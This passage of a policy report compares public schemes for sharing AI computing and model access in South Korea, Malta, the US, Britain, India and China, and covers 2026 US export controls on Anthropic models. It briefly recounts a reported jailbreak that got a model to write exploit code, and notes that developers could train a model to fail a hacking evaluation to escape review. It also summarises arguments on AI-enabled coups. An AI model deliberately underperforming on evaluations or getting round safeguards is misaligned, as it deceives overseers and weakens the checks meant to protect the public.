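The ministry's planning figure is much lower. In 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, an official says about 2,000 B200 chips could serve 10 million daily users, or 5,000 per chip. At that rate, the 512 chips supplied in 2026 would serve 2.6 million people a day. Each of the three groups hopes for about 5 million monthly users by the end of December. These figures may be compatible, because many monthly users will not use the service every day and the operators must also contribute their own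 resources.

Money Today's *[Exclusive] 'AI for All'* (2026) puts the rent for a B200 at 6.6 million won a month, or about $5,000. The table uses that price to estimate the cost of serving all 23 million people every day. The last row is a hypothetical case in which agents raise each person's use from 2,000 to 100,000 tokens a day and everything else stays the same as in Nam's estimate.

| Assumption | Daily users per chip | Chips needed | Rent per year |
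|---|---|---|---|
| Nam's short questions and medium-sized model | 72,000 | About 320 | $19 million |
| The ministry's planning figure | 5,000 | 4,600 | $276 million |
| Heavy use of agents | 1,440 | About 16,000 | $960 million |

The government planned to spend 250 billion won ($189 million) on AI for All in 2027 and the same amount each year until 2030. (The dollar figure uses the exchange rate in The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026).) In 2027, about 170 billion won would go to renting the 2,000 chips, 10 billion to each group for running its service, and the remaining 50 billion to helping other companies develop agents that work with all three services. Parliament passed the budget on 2 December and kept the ministry's planned total for AI. But the ministry then released only about two pages on how it would spend its money, according to SBS's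 *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조…'AI 대전환' 확대*, so the final amount for AI for All is uncertain.

If heavy use of agents becomes normal, the planned budget would cover only a small part of the demand. A service that promises unlimited use can't cap the number of questions, so its operator would have to ration in other ways, such as making people wait or sending more of their questions to a small model. KT's service will automatically choose between several models depending on the task. Users would find it hard to tell whether it had picked a small model because the question was easy or because there weren't enough chips.

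### Agents that apply for benefits

At first, a citizen who loses access to one of the three chatbots will be able to register with the other two, use Naver's free AI, or go back to the free version of ChatGPT. These alternatives would be worth nearly as much to a household as the benefit itself, so a threat to close someone's account would do little to discourage disloyalty.

The public agents are supposed to find government services that a person may be entitled to, notify the person in advance, check whether they qualify and submit the application. They could help many people who miss out on benefits because they have never heard of them or find the forms too daunting. SK Telecom also plans for its agent to phone shops and government offices that have no suitable online system.

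Foreign companies would struggle to copy this service because the government controls the connections it needs. A Kakao executive presented this as a selling point, saying Korean services could do what foreign AI cannot if the state linked enough data and services in finance, health care and public administration. The operators' main advantage over ChatGPT would then depend on permission that officials could give or withdraw.

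How much power this gives the state over citizens depends on whether the older ways of applying remain available. Someone who can still visit an office or fill in a web form would lose some convenience without the agent, but no benefits. An executive at LG Uplus, a member of Kakao's group, has suggested that ministries use AI for All as a common channel instead of each building its own AI service. That would probably save money, but if governments later closed offices because most people had switched to agents, anyone who lost their account could in practice lose access to welfare.

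The agents will also need sensitive information. An agent applying for housing support, for example, might need details of a family's income, debts and health. The Korea Times' *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (2026) reports that SK Telecom's agent will also handle identity checks and payments. The same company could hold this information alongside a user's questions about politics, religion or a difficult employer.

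Under the terms explained in July, the companies store and manage user data and are responsible for leaks and errors. They can use the data to improve their services if users consent, or after removing information that identifies users. The government says it will monitor this closely. Leaving conversations with three companies is safer than putting them all in a ministry database. But the companies will depend on the ministry for chips and connections to public services, so they may find it hard to refuse an informal request for information about a user.

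South Korea is changing its privacy rules at the same time. From 9 March 2027, a revised law will let developers use lawfully collected personal data to build AI when anonymised or pseudonymised data would not be enough. They will have to show a public benefit, add stronger safeguards and get approval from the Personal Information Protection Commission. Segye Ilbo's *프롬프트 인젝션·과도한 권한 위험"… 에이전틱 AI 기준 만든다* reports that the commission also plans to publish guidance on AI agents by the end of 2026. Participants in its discussions wanted standards for how long companies may keep personal information in an agent's logs and memory. The free AI services could be in use before companies have had time to adapt to the guidance.

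### Malta's agreement with OpenAI

Malta relies on a single foreign supplier. A public authority distributes one-year ChatGPT Plus subscriptions to people who complete the state course. Like Progresa's school attendance rule, the course requirement has nothing to do with politics, and the course may help people who would not otherwise know how to use a subscription.

In November 2026 the Maltese minister responsible refused to publish the contract with OpenAI. The contract would help citizens judge what the state had given in return for the subscriptions. ChatGPT Plus has long sold for $20 a month, or $240 a year, but a government buying in bulk might pay far less, and OpenAI might accept a low price to gain customers who will later pay for their own subscriptions. South Korea's planned spending is public and comes to about $19 a year for each of the 10 million daily users it expects. The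 operators also put their own money into the Korean services, so the comparison is rough.

Malta held a general election in 2026, and a free subscription might help a government win votes. The scheme would still not be patronage, because an opposition supporter who finishes the course gets the same ChatGPT as everyone else. A ban like Mexico's on expanding the scheme shortly before an election would help remove any suspicion. The timing of South Korea's launch is less questionable, because its local elections were in June 2026 and its next parliamentary election is not due until April 2028.

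Choosing OpenAI gives Maltese users an established product straight away, without the cost of developing a national one. But the state has little influence over OpenAI, because Malta has just over half a million people and losing it as a customer would barely affect the company. South Korea's three operators need chips from the ministry and compete for them. If one performs badly, the ministry can move its support to another company, whereas Malta would have to negotiate a new agreement.

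A second supplier protects users only if it makes its own decisions. Three Korean companies might all follow the same informal request from a minister, while OpenAI could more easily ignore such a request from Malta. But a Maltese user whom OpenAI suspends has no other subscription from the state. People in both countries can still use commercial services or run open-weight models themselves.

The Maltese benefit lasts a year, after which a recipient has to pay, return to a free version or hope that the government extends the scheme. Each extension would let the government change the conditions and OpenAI change the price. A person who had built a business around the paid version by then would be in a weak position, while someone who only used it to draft letters would lose little.

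South Korean support will last longer but is not permanent either. The agreements with the three groups run until 31 December 2030, and parliament has to approve the money each year. President Lee Jae Myung's term is due to end in June 2030, so a successor would probably decide what happens next. By then the agents might handle so many applications for public services that ending the scheme would be very unpopular. This would protect users from a sudden withdrawal, but it could also make the three operators very hard to replace.

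Malaysia has a narrower scheme, which gives free AI subscriptions to young people. Age is easy to check and leaves officials little room for favouritism. But people lose the benefit once they pass the age limit, whatever they earn, so a rich student gets a subscription while a low-paid worker of 40 gets nothing. A course requirement like Malta's at least lets older people qualify.

### From a citizen dividend to a future fund

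South Korea also considered giving people money. A "citizen dividend" was proposed in May 2026, but by July plans for a future fund to support industry and the young had replaced it. The government's budget plan in September included a new "future response fund", which may be the same idea under another name. The science ministry's part of the fund was 8.3 trillion won, or about $6.3 billion, according to 이, in *[2027 예산안] 과기부, 29.6조 편성…'AI 대전환' 9.4조 투입*.

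If the government had divided that sum equally among roughly 52 million people, each would have received about 160,000 won, or $120. That would not change many people's lives much, and there is a fair case for investing the money instead. A new research centre or training programme might benefit people for decades, including those who have not yet started work.

But the two plans would distribute power differently. An equal payment, like Alaska's, leaves officials little to decide apart from its size. Officials who support industry have to choose among projects, which gives firms a reason to stay on good terms with them. The science ministry would make those choices while also deciding which companies received chips for AI for All and which models counted as Korean.

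## Public computing for researchers and start-ups

South Korea's science ministry supplies chips to three companies, which serve the public. Other governments give computing time directly to the researchers and start-ups that will use it. There is rarely enough for everyone who applies, so the allocating body needs a rule for choosing among applicants. Countries have tried quite different rules.

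### How an American team gets chips

The United States launched a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, leads it with other agencies and private donors. A team can apply if its project involves AI and it works through an eligible organisation in the country, usually a university or non-profit. Dahan (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, sets out the steps:

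1. The team sends a proposal of up to three pages, including a calculation of how much computing it needs.
2. At least two reviewers assess it, in rounds held about once a month. They look at the project's fit with NSF's focus areas, its feasibility, the team's experience and whether the team really needs the pilot's machines.
3. A committee matches successful projects to resources. Every organisation that supplies resources has a representative on it, and it can change the amount or the machine.
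4. The team hears within three months and waits another one to three weeks for access. It then has 12 months to use the award, and must make its results public.

An award may be chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), credits with a cloud company or tokens from a hosted model. A team that runs out of time can ask for an extension, according to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Allocations*.

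Much depends on the calculation. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, show applicants a weak request for 18,000 hours on machines with four chips each, which is 72,000 chip-hours. The earlier experiments it cites come to 5,600 at most, and the request never explains the gap. In a request they call excellent, a team plans 200 training runs of about 500 chip-hours each and splits them between two supercomputers. If half the runs go to the one with Nvidia chips, the sum is

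$$200 \times 500 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 50{,}000\text{ chip-hours}$$

which is what the team asked for.

A team can make that calculation only if somebody has already trained something similar and recorded the resources it used. This favours experienced groups, even though the published rules provide for equal treatment whatever an institution's size. NSF has since added a smaller start-up award, which gives a team up to three months on one resource after a two-week review. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, Cornell University used one to build KnotGym, which tests whether AI models can tie and untie virtual knots.

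### Demand, supply and donors

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states in its first two and a half years, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (2026). The first 35 awards included projects to study the safety of language models, map melting permafrost and identify farm pests (Department of Energy, *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*).

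Demand exceeded supply early on. Antypas (2025), in *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, counted more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects by April 2025. Some applicants may still have been waiting for a decision, so these figures don't give a reliable acceptance rate. Only about 80 per cent of the donors' resources were in use at the time, so part of the problem was probably a mismatch between what companies offered and what researchers wanted.

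Dahan lists about 1,360 of Nvidia's H100 and closely related chips in the federally funded systems. If all 900 teams shared them equally and at once, each would have about one and a half chips. In practice, the awards are spread over several years, and many teams use older chips or company credits. But the supercomputers have other users. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that several of the pilot's original machines also run simulations and materials research.

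Private companies and non-profits, 28 of them by 2026, supply much of the rest. Microsoft and IBM provide cloud computing, while OpenAI and Anthropic provide access to models. Voltage Park, a smaller cloud company, promised a million hours on H100 chips (*5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*), enough to keep about 114 chips running for a year. By March 2025, 172 projects were using industry resources and 266 were using federal agencies' resources, with some using both.

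Donors can stop giving, and NSF can't order them to continue. In September 2025 the pilot listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause", and all three were still paused in January 2026. This made three major providers of AI computing unavailable to new applicants, although no public body had decided that they should be.

Donors may also learn who is applying and why, because they sit on the matching committee. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to be hidden from private partners, which would help a team planning to publish something embarrassing about a donor's product. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, for example, used the pilot's computers to show that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code. A team that needed credits for a particular company's hosted model would find it harder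 to hide its plans from that company.

Since August 2025, some donors have also offered to work closely with selected teams, in what the pilot calls Deep Partnerships. In *Two Years In*, OpenMined, one of these partners, welcomes the chance for sustained, hands-on collaboration. Project areas, deadlines and review times vary by partner, so donors probably have more influence over these awards than over ordinary ones.

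Free credits can leave a recipient dependent on the donor. Another of Michael and Middelkoop's model requests comes from a public data portal with about a million users a month, which wanted to answer their questions with OpenAI's GPT-4o. It expected to use 50 million input tokens a month at $5 per million and 75 million output tokens at $15:

$$(50 \times \$5) + (75 \times \$15) = \$1{,}375\text{ a month}$$

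(The request gives $1,335, which is a small arithmetic error.) After 12 months the portal would have to win another award, find about $16,500 a year or rebuild its service around a different model. The donation would cost OpenAI less than the list price if the model costs less than that to run, and it would introduce a million people to the product.

### The 2026 operations centre

In September 2026 NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The operations centre's job is to turn the pilot into a permanent service, with one website for all the resources, training for users, and staff who coordinate the suppliers. NSF described the centre as the operational foundation for a national resource.

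The centre will have less power than its name suggests. Under NSF's rules for the award, set out in *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), it will get no money to buy or operate the machines that researchers use, or to hold competitions to choose them. NSF will oversee the centre and will review its performance after two years. Users will have a forum with an elected chair and board, and donors have a separate forum, which NSF attends.

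Dividing the work this way makes it harder for one office to favour its friends. It also leaves the big decisions with NSF, which sets the focus areas that reviewers apply. Garrido-Merchán lists Elinor Ostrom's conditions for lasting shared resources, which include a say for users in changing the rules and a cheap way to settle disputes. An elected users' board is a step towards giving users that say, if NSF listens to it.

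The centre also does not guarantee a supply of chips. FedScoop reported that when NSF invited bids in September 2025, Congress had not authorised a full-scale version of the resource, despite support from both parties. The $35 million pays for coordination, at $7 million a year, and the computing still depends on other federal budgets and on donors.

### Credits that lapse in Britain

DiRAC is a British supercomputing service for theoretical physicists, astronomers and cosmologists. Reviewers judge each application's science and computing plan separately, and successful teams get credits measured in processor-hours. Unused credits lapse every quarter. According to *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), DiRAC also considers past use when it sets priorities. It follows up on small projects that use less than 50 per cent of their allocation and large ones that use less than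 80 per cent.

Suppose a large project wins 1.2 million hours for the year, or 300,000 a quarter. It spends most of the first quarter fixing a bug and uses only 120,000. The team loses the other 180,000 hours and has to explain why it used only 40 per cent of that quarter's allocation.

The rule has a sensible purpose, since electricity takes about £2 million of DiRAC's £5.5 million annual budget and a group that hoards hours keeps other people off the machines. But a team about to lose its credits has a reason to run even useless jobs. Zachariadis and colleagues make the related complaint that research computing in general usually charges people for the time they reserve, not for the work the machine does in that time.

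They also simulated a queue of 500 jobs, each with a deadline and a scientific value. A scheduler that had full information in advance finished all 500 on time and kept the machine 61 per cent busy. Serving jobs in order of arrival kept it 82 per cent busy but finished only 341 on time, losing about a third of the scientific value. The workload was artificial and the simulation did not test DiRAC's expiry rule, but it does show that a busy machine is poor evidence that computing time is being allocated well.

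Careful review takes a lot of staff time. DiRAC assesses about 67 applications a round, and operators told the researchers that allocation reviews could take 60 to 100 staff hours. Early-career researchers and people in fields with little tradition of using supercomputers, such as biology and the social sciences, have the most trouble with the process. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from interviews with seven organisations and ten survey replies, mostly from people who run or fund the services. The proposed remedy is a quick route for small requests, much like the American start-up award. ACCESS, NSF's older programme for all fields of science, already examines large requests more closely than small ones.

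No British operator managed to release job records to the project in time. Zachariadis and colleagues want services to record anonymised reasons for refusing requests, which would let outsiders check whether the published criteria determine who gets computing time.

### Thousands of chips for one Indian start-up

India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years. Private data-centre companies bid to supply AI chips. Officials approve start-ups, universities and public bodies as users, and the mission normally pays up to 40 per cent of their bill. By the end of May 2025 it had secured 34,333 chips, at an average price to users of under 70 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour.

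The mission also picks companies to build Indian AI models. Its first choice, in April 2025, was Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, which won the use of 4,096 H100 chips for six months. That was 12 per cent of the chips the scheme had lined up by the end of May, and three times the number of H100-class chips on the American pilot's federal list. Six months' use of them is about 18 million chip-hours, some 360 times the request that Michael and Middelkoop call excellent.

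Three more companies joined Sarvam that May and eight more groups in September. One of them, BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, was due to receive about 9.9 billion rupees. The money went to several groups but was heavily concentrated on a few projects.

A government that wants a national model has to choose who gets its chips, because training a large model takes thousands of them working together. Dividing 4,096 chips among 900 teams would give each team between four and five. The drawback is that a few officials and advisers decide which companies get the chance, and a start-up that misses out has to compete with one that trained its model largely at public expense.

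### Vouchers in Chinese cities

Many Chinese cities subsidise companies that buy computing power. An approved company gets a voucher for part of its computing bill and spends it at a data centre on the city's list. The Financial Times counted at least 17 cities that had promised such vouchers by March 2024, typically worth between $140,000 and $280,000 each. In July 2025, Shanghai announced vouchers worth 600 million yuan (about $84 million) in total.

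Shenzhen's scheme, announced in December 2024, offers up to 500 million yuan a year towards the cost of renting computing power to train models. It covers up to half of a recipient's cost, or up to 60 per cent for a start-up, with a limit of 10 million yuan per recipient. A start-up with a 5 million yuan contract could get 3 million and would have to pay the other 2 million itself. An established company with a 20 million yuan contract could get 10 million. The higher rate favours start-ups, but companies that can afford larger contracts can still receive more money.

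If every recipient claimed the maximum, Shenzhen's budget would cover only 50 of them. These figures are limits that cities set in advance, so they don't show how much companies claimed or which ones benefited.

Vouchers weaken the supplier's power over the recipient, because a company that gets bad service from one data centre can take its next contract to another. The city's power depends on who chooses the approved companies and data centres. If officials approve every company that meets published criteria, and many independent data centres, they have little discretion. If the only approved data centre belongs to the city, the voucher is much the same as a direct allocation. Recipients need the voucher for their own work, so it gives them less freedom than the tradeable tokens Sam Altman has suggested.

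| | US pilot | DiRAC | IndiaAI Mission | Chinese city vouchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses recipients | Reviewers, then a committee that includes suppliers | Scientific and technical reviewers | Officials and their advisers | City officials |
| What recipients get | Free machine time or company credits | Hours on DiRAC's machines | Cheaper hours on private companies' chips | Money off a computing bill |
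| Choice of supplier | Team asks, committee decides | None outside DiRAC | Approved companies | Approved data centres |
| When it ends | Normally after 12 months | Unused credits lapse each quarter | End of the approved project, six months for Sarvam | When the voucher or the city's budget runs out |

### The authorization gap

A company or public agency can grant a research team access to a model, but the team's university decides whether staff and students may use it, and with what data. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) calls this difference between winning an award and being allowed to use it the authorization gap.

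Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University in New York, reviewed 15 programmes in September 2026 and compared the ten that were open to academics and met the study's other conditions. OpenAI ran two and Anthropic four. The others were the American pilot and schemes at the University of Toronto, Stanford University and a group of Connecticut institutions. Lavinda used AI models to help code each programme's public documents for eligibility, duration, responsibility and use.

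The study looked for hidden requirements for applicants and found only three across the ten programmes. Nine programmes stated clearly who could apply, but information about later stages was less complete. Six did not say how long access lasted, and seven published no measure of whether recipients used their access or what they achieved. For eight or nine, the documents did not establish that a successful applicant could start the intended work without further permission from an institution.

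That last figure includes unclear cases. Five of the ten programmes also received different labels in the two rounds of coding, such as a possible problem in one round and an unclear case in the other. The coding covered only the documents Lavinda had saved. It marks the American pilot's duration as unstated, although the pilot's training slides give it as 12 months. The study is better evidence of poor documentation than of how often researchers get stuck.

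One team in the study got stuck. It had won a shared workspace with 25 places at a university that required a review even for free AI tools. Lavinda, who led the team, asked for permission to use the workspace with public data and supervised students. The system created a ticket, but 18 days later nobody had given a substantive reply, and the university still had not answered when the study came out.

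A delay of eighteen days is only 5 per cent of a year-long award, but it would be a fifth of a three-month one if the award period had already started. A university with a lawyer, a security team and an existing contract with the AI company can probably start using the same award quickly. Two teams might therefore win identical credits under a fair rule and do very different amounts of research with them. Lavinda suggests that programmes publish how many winners start using their award and how long it takes them.

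### Who has gained so far

The American pilot has clearly spread geographically, from 42 states in April 2025 to all 50. Whether it has reached many researchers who previously had nothing is harder to tell. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that the most research-intensive universities had about 71 per cent of users and three-quarters of computing time on national resources from 2014 to 2023, before the pilot began. Dividing each group's share of time by its share of users shows how much an average user in the first group got compared with one elsewhere:

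$$\frac{75/71}{25/29} \approx 1.2$$

A typical user at a leading university got only about 20 per cent more time. Most of the concentration arose because so many of the users came from those universities. This is partly expected, since many computing researchers work there. But it suggests that simpler applications and local technical help would widen access more than another change to how reviewers divide the hours. The pilot may have improved access since 2024, but a count of 900 teams doesn't show whether it has.

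India's programme has given new companies a chance to train large models, but it has made a handful of them far better equipped than their rivals. It also relies heavily on a few suppliers. In the first round, announced in January 2025, about 77 per cent of the chips on offer (14,376 of 18,693) were Nvidia H100s or H200s. One company, Yotta, offered 9,216 chips, roughly half of the total. Much of the public money therefore probably goes to Nvidia. Price competition between data centres should limit how much of the subsidy the data centres keep.

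In the United States, the federally funded systems for general AI work also rely almost entirely on Nvidia, but NSF gives researchers access to specialised chips from Intel, Cerebras and other makers, which may help those companies find users. The government doesn't pay for donated cloud credits, but the donors benefit because researchers are trained on their products.

Without these programmes, most academics would have little access to computing power. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four chips at a time and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. Companies produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models that year. A team that NSF turns down can still apply directly to OpenAI or Anthropic for credits, but both companies also supply the pilot, so the people it asks may have already seen its proposal.

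## The United States government's control over who may use the strongest models

The American research pilot gives scientists computing time they could not otherwise afford. In June 2026, another part of the government began deciding who could use AI models that companies were already selling. It allocated access by giving or refusing permission, without any money changing hands. It did this first through an export-control order against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and then through a testing framework it has never published.

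### From a voluntary order to a worldwide shutdown

The first limit on access came from a company, Anthropic, which in April 2026 announced Mythos, a model it judged too dangerous for general release because of its ability to find weaknesses in software. According to Mondaq's *License To Model*, Anthropic let only a few dozen security firms, large technology companies and the US government test it, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Mythos reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades.

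On 2 June President Trump responded by signing an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the framework covered. Developers could then give the government access to those models up to 30 days before other "trusted partners", whom developers and officials would choose together. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

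A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners, while Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public. On 12 June the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those inside the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

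On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to organisations named in an annex to a second letter, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He lifted the controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions later that month.

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but it announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that, at the government's request, it would start with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It added that this should not become the "long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch twelve days later.

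### The security case

A flaw in a popular program exposes every hospital and bank that runs it. A model that finds such flaws helps defenders and attackers alike, but defenders need longer because they must write a repair and get everyone to install it, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired machine. If defenders get the model a few weeks early, they can fix many of the flaws before attackers start looking for them. The June order set up a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies find flaws, confirm them and distribute repairs. It also aimed to get security tools to places with few experts, such as rural hospitals and local utilities.

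Control over who may use these models matters because they could help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos 5 above every other model, and above all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The largest version of GPT-5.6 found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but it did not assemble a complete attack by itself in OpenAI's tests.

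Safeguards on a public model reduce the danger but do not remove it. Anthropic doubts that any developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its safeguards. It expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. The company earns money from a release while other people suffer most of the harm from an attack, so it may accept more risk than the public would.

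A government may also have to act faster than ordinary rule-making allows. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the administration's account of what happened in June, as told by its former AI adviser David Sacks. In that account, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a jailbreak that made a "cyber weapon" operable. Officials asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and when Anthropic refused, they turned to export controls as a last resort.

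Anthropic gives a very different account. According to the company, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and write code that exploited one of them. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, every model it tried could write the same code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5. A security researcher quoted by the R Street Institute thought the Amazon team had only asked what "normal defenders would ask AI".

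If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable 5 hardly hindered attackers and deprived defenders of a useful tool. The company had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but the government has published no evidence against it. Government pressure led to a new filter, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The case for this recall is much weaker than the strong general case for giving defenders a head start.

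### By what rule

The government never published its criteria for access to these models, so nobody outside it can check whether they determined who got in.

Lutnick's first letter cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but it applied to every foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not explain which military uses the models made possible. It is also unclear whether letting someone type questions to a model on an American computer counts as exporting it. For years the Commerce Department had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm accepts that concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide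 ban on those grounds.

Few people took part in the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed it (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but a private letter to one company doesn't need their agreement.

Because the letter was secret, the motive for it was also unclear. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found no explanation for why Commerce had singled out Anthropic. The Pentagon had been trying to blacklist the company since February, after it refused to let the military use its models without restriction. It is therefore reasonable to suspect retaliation, but the evidence is mixed, because two weeks later officials also held back GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI was on much better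 terms with them.

The conditions for lifting the controls covered much more than the jailbreak. DW reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company did not meet these commitments. Charles Reich worried about this kind of bargain, but these conditions all concern security, and Anthropic had offered similar help before. The James Madison Institute warns that a later administration could use the same position to demand control over what models are allowed to say.

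### The framework nobody can read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the start of August. They then told a handful of technology firms that they would not publish it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. A company that was not at the briefing would have had trouble deciding whether to take part.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued to see the framework, its legal basis and the names of the trusted partners. It obtained 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026) thought they revealed the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October the government refused to hand over any of the 30 further records it had found, including the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review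 Framework* (2026). The government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. If developers knew the questions in the NSA's hacking test, they could train a model to fail them and so escape review. Foreign governments might also learn from the questions which weaknesses worry American officials most. Neither reason applies to the criteria for choosing trusted partners or to the legal authority for the reviews. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reported that a White House spokesperson defended withholding even unclassified material, saying that the government would not "broadcast" it to everyone.

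Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August, that the government's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single step did. The government sets the standard, helps choose who gets early access and decides when the public gets access. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether it stops companies sharing models with foreign governments. Protect Democracy later failed to get records that might have answered these questions.

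The label is fair for a company that can't risk a fight with the federal government. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. Critics on the right, including the Foundation for American Innovation in *What Should Be Done* (2026), reached the same conclusion as Conner. But no developer is known to have refused a review since June, so nobody knows what would happen to one that did. OpenAI submitted its Astra model in September, and Sam Altman called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

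### Appealing against a refusal

The executive order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court. A regional hospital that wanted early access to Mythos 5 and was not on the list would have no official criteria to cite and no appeal under the order.

The export controls were only slightly easier to challenge. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export-control law from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. A plaintiff can still argue that officials exceeded their legal powers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, made this argument on 23 June, and The Next Web (2026) reported that it would also ask the judge to block enforcement of the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left the court with little reason to hurry. Even in a full trial, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Judicial review of agency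 action* would have let the government show classified evidence to the judge alone, so Anthropic might have had to answer a case it could not see.

Courts restrained the government in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In late August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the attempt to blacklist the company was "illegal and baseless", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The government had to produce its reasons, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes that record as "slim". The case took six months, although Lin had temporarily blocked the measures much earlier. The Fable 5 shutdown lasted 19 days, and a small software firm that depended on the model could have lost its customers long before a final ruling.

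Most users had a reasonable alternative, because Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 kept working. The 19 days were more alarming for other governments. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that President Macron of France warned at a summit that June about a country that could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. It names Chinese models that anyone can download as the obvious alternative. Anthropic had no alternative, since it could not choose another government to regulate it.

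### Exclusive access as a route to power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that restricting the strongest models to a few people could itself be dangerous. Anyone who wants to seize power needs help from many others, such as soldiers and officials, who may refuse. Very capable AI could do much of that work instead. Opponents with equally capable AI could use it to defend themselves. But a few officials or company leaders with sole access to a superhuman model could use it for hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design, and increase their power until they could take control.

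Their remedy is to share the strongest systems among several institutions that can check one another. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that no single company could sabotage all of them.

The danger of exclusive access depends on how far ahead the restricted model is and how long the restriction lasts. Thirty days of exclusive access to a model slightly better than the public ones would probably not be enough to overthrow a government. A month could matter much more if AI began to improve itself quickly. The restriction might also never end if a model were so dangerous that nobody released it.

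Smaller abuses could come much sooner. Conner imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a trusted partner before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but voters would have no way to find out because the list of partners is secret.

The June order gives access to several agencies, including the NSA, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security, but all of them answer to the president. It gives no access to Congress or the courts. Members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick about the Anthropic order had to rely on "publicly available accounts" to describe what the department had done, according to their letter (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that the administration had also told the government's main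 civilian testing unit to stop publishing its assessments of models.

Following Davidson and colleagues' advice more closely would mean giving early access to independent laboratories and to testers who work for Congress, with members of both parties in charge. This partly conflicts with the security case, because a spy could bribe or hack each extra user. The added risk should be modest if testers use the model on the developer's computers. Giving each institution its own copy of the weights would be much riskier.

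### Gates kept by companies

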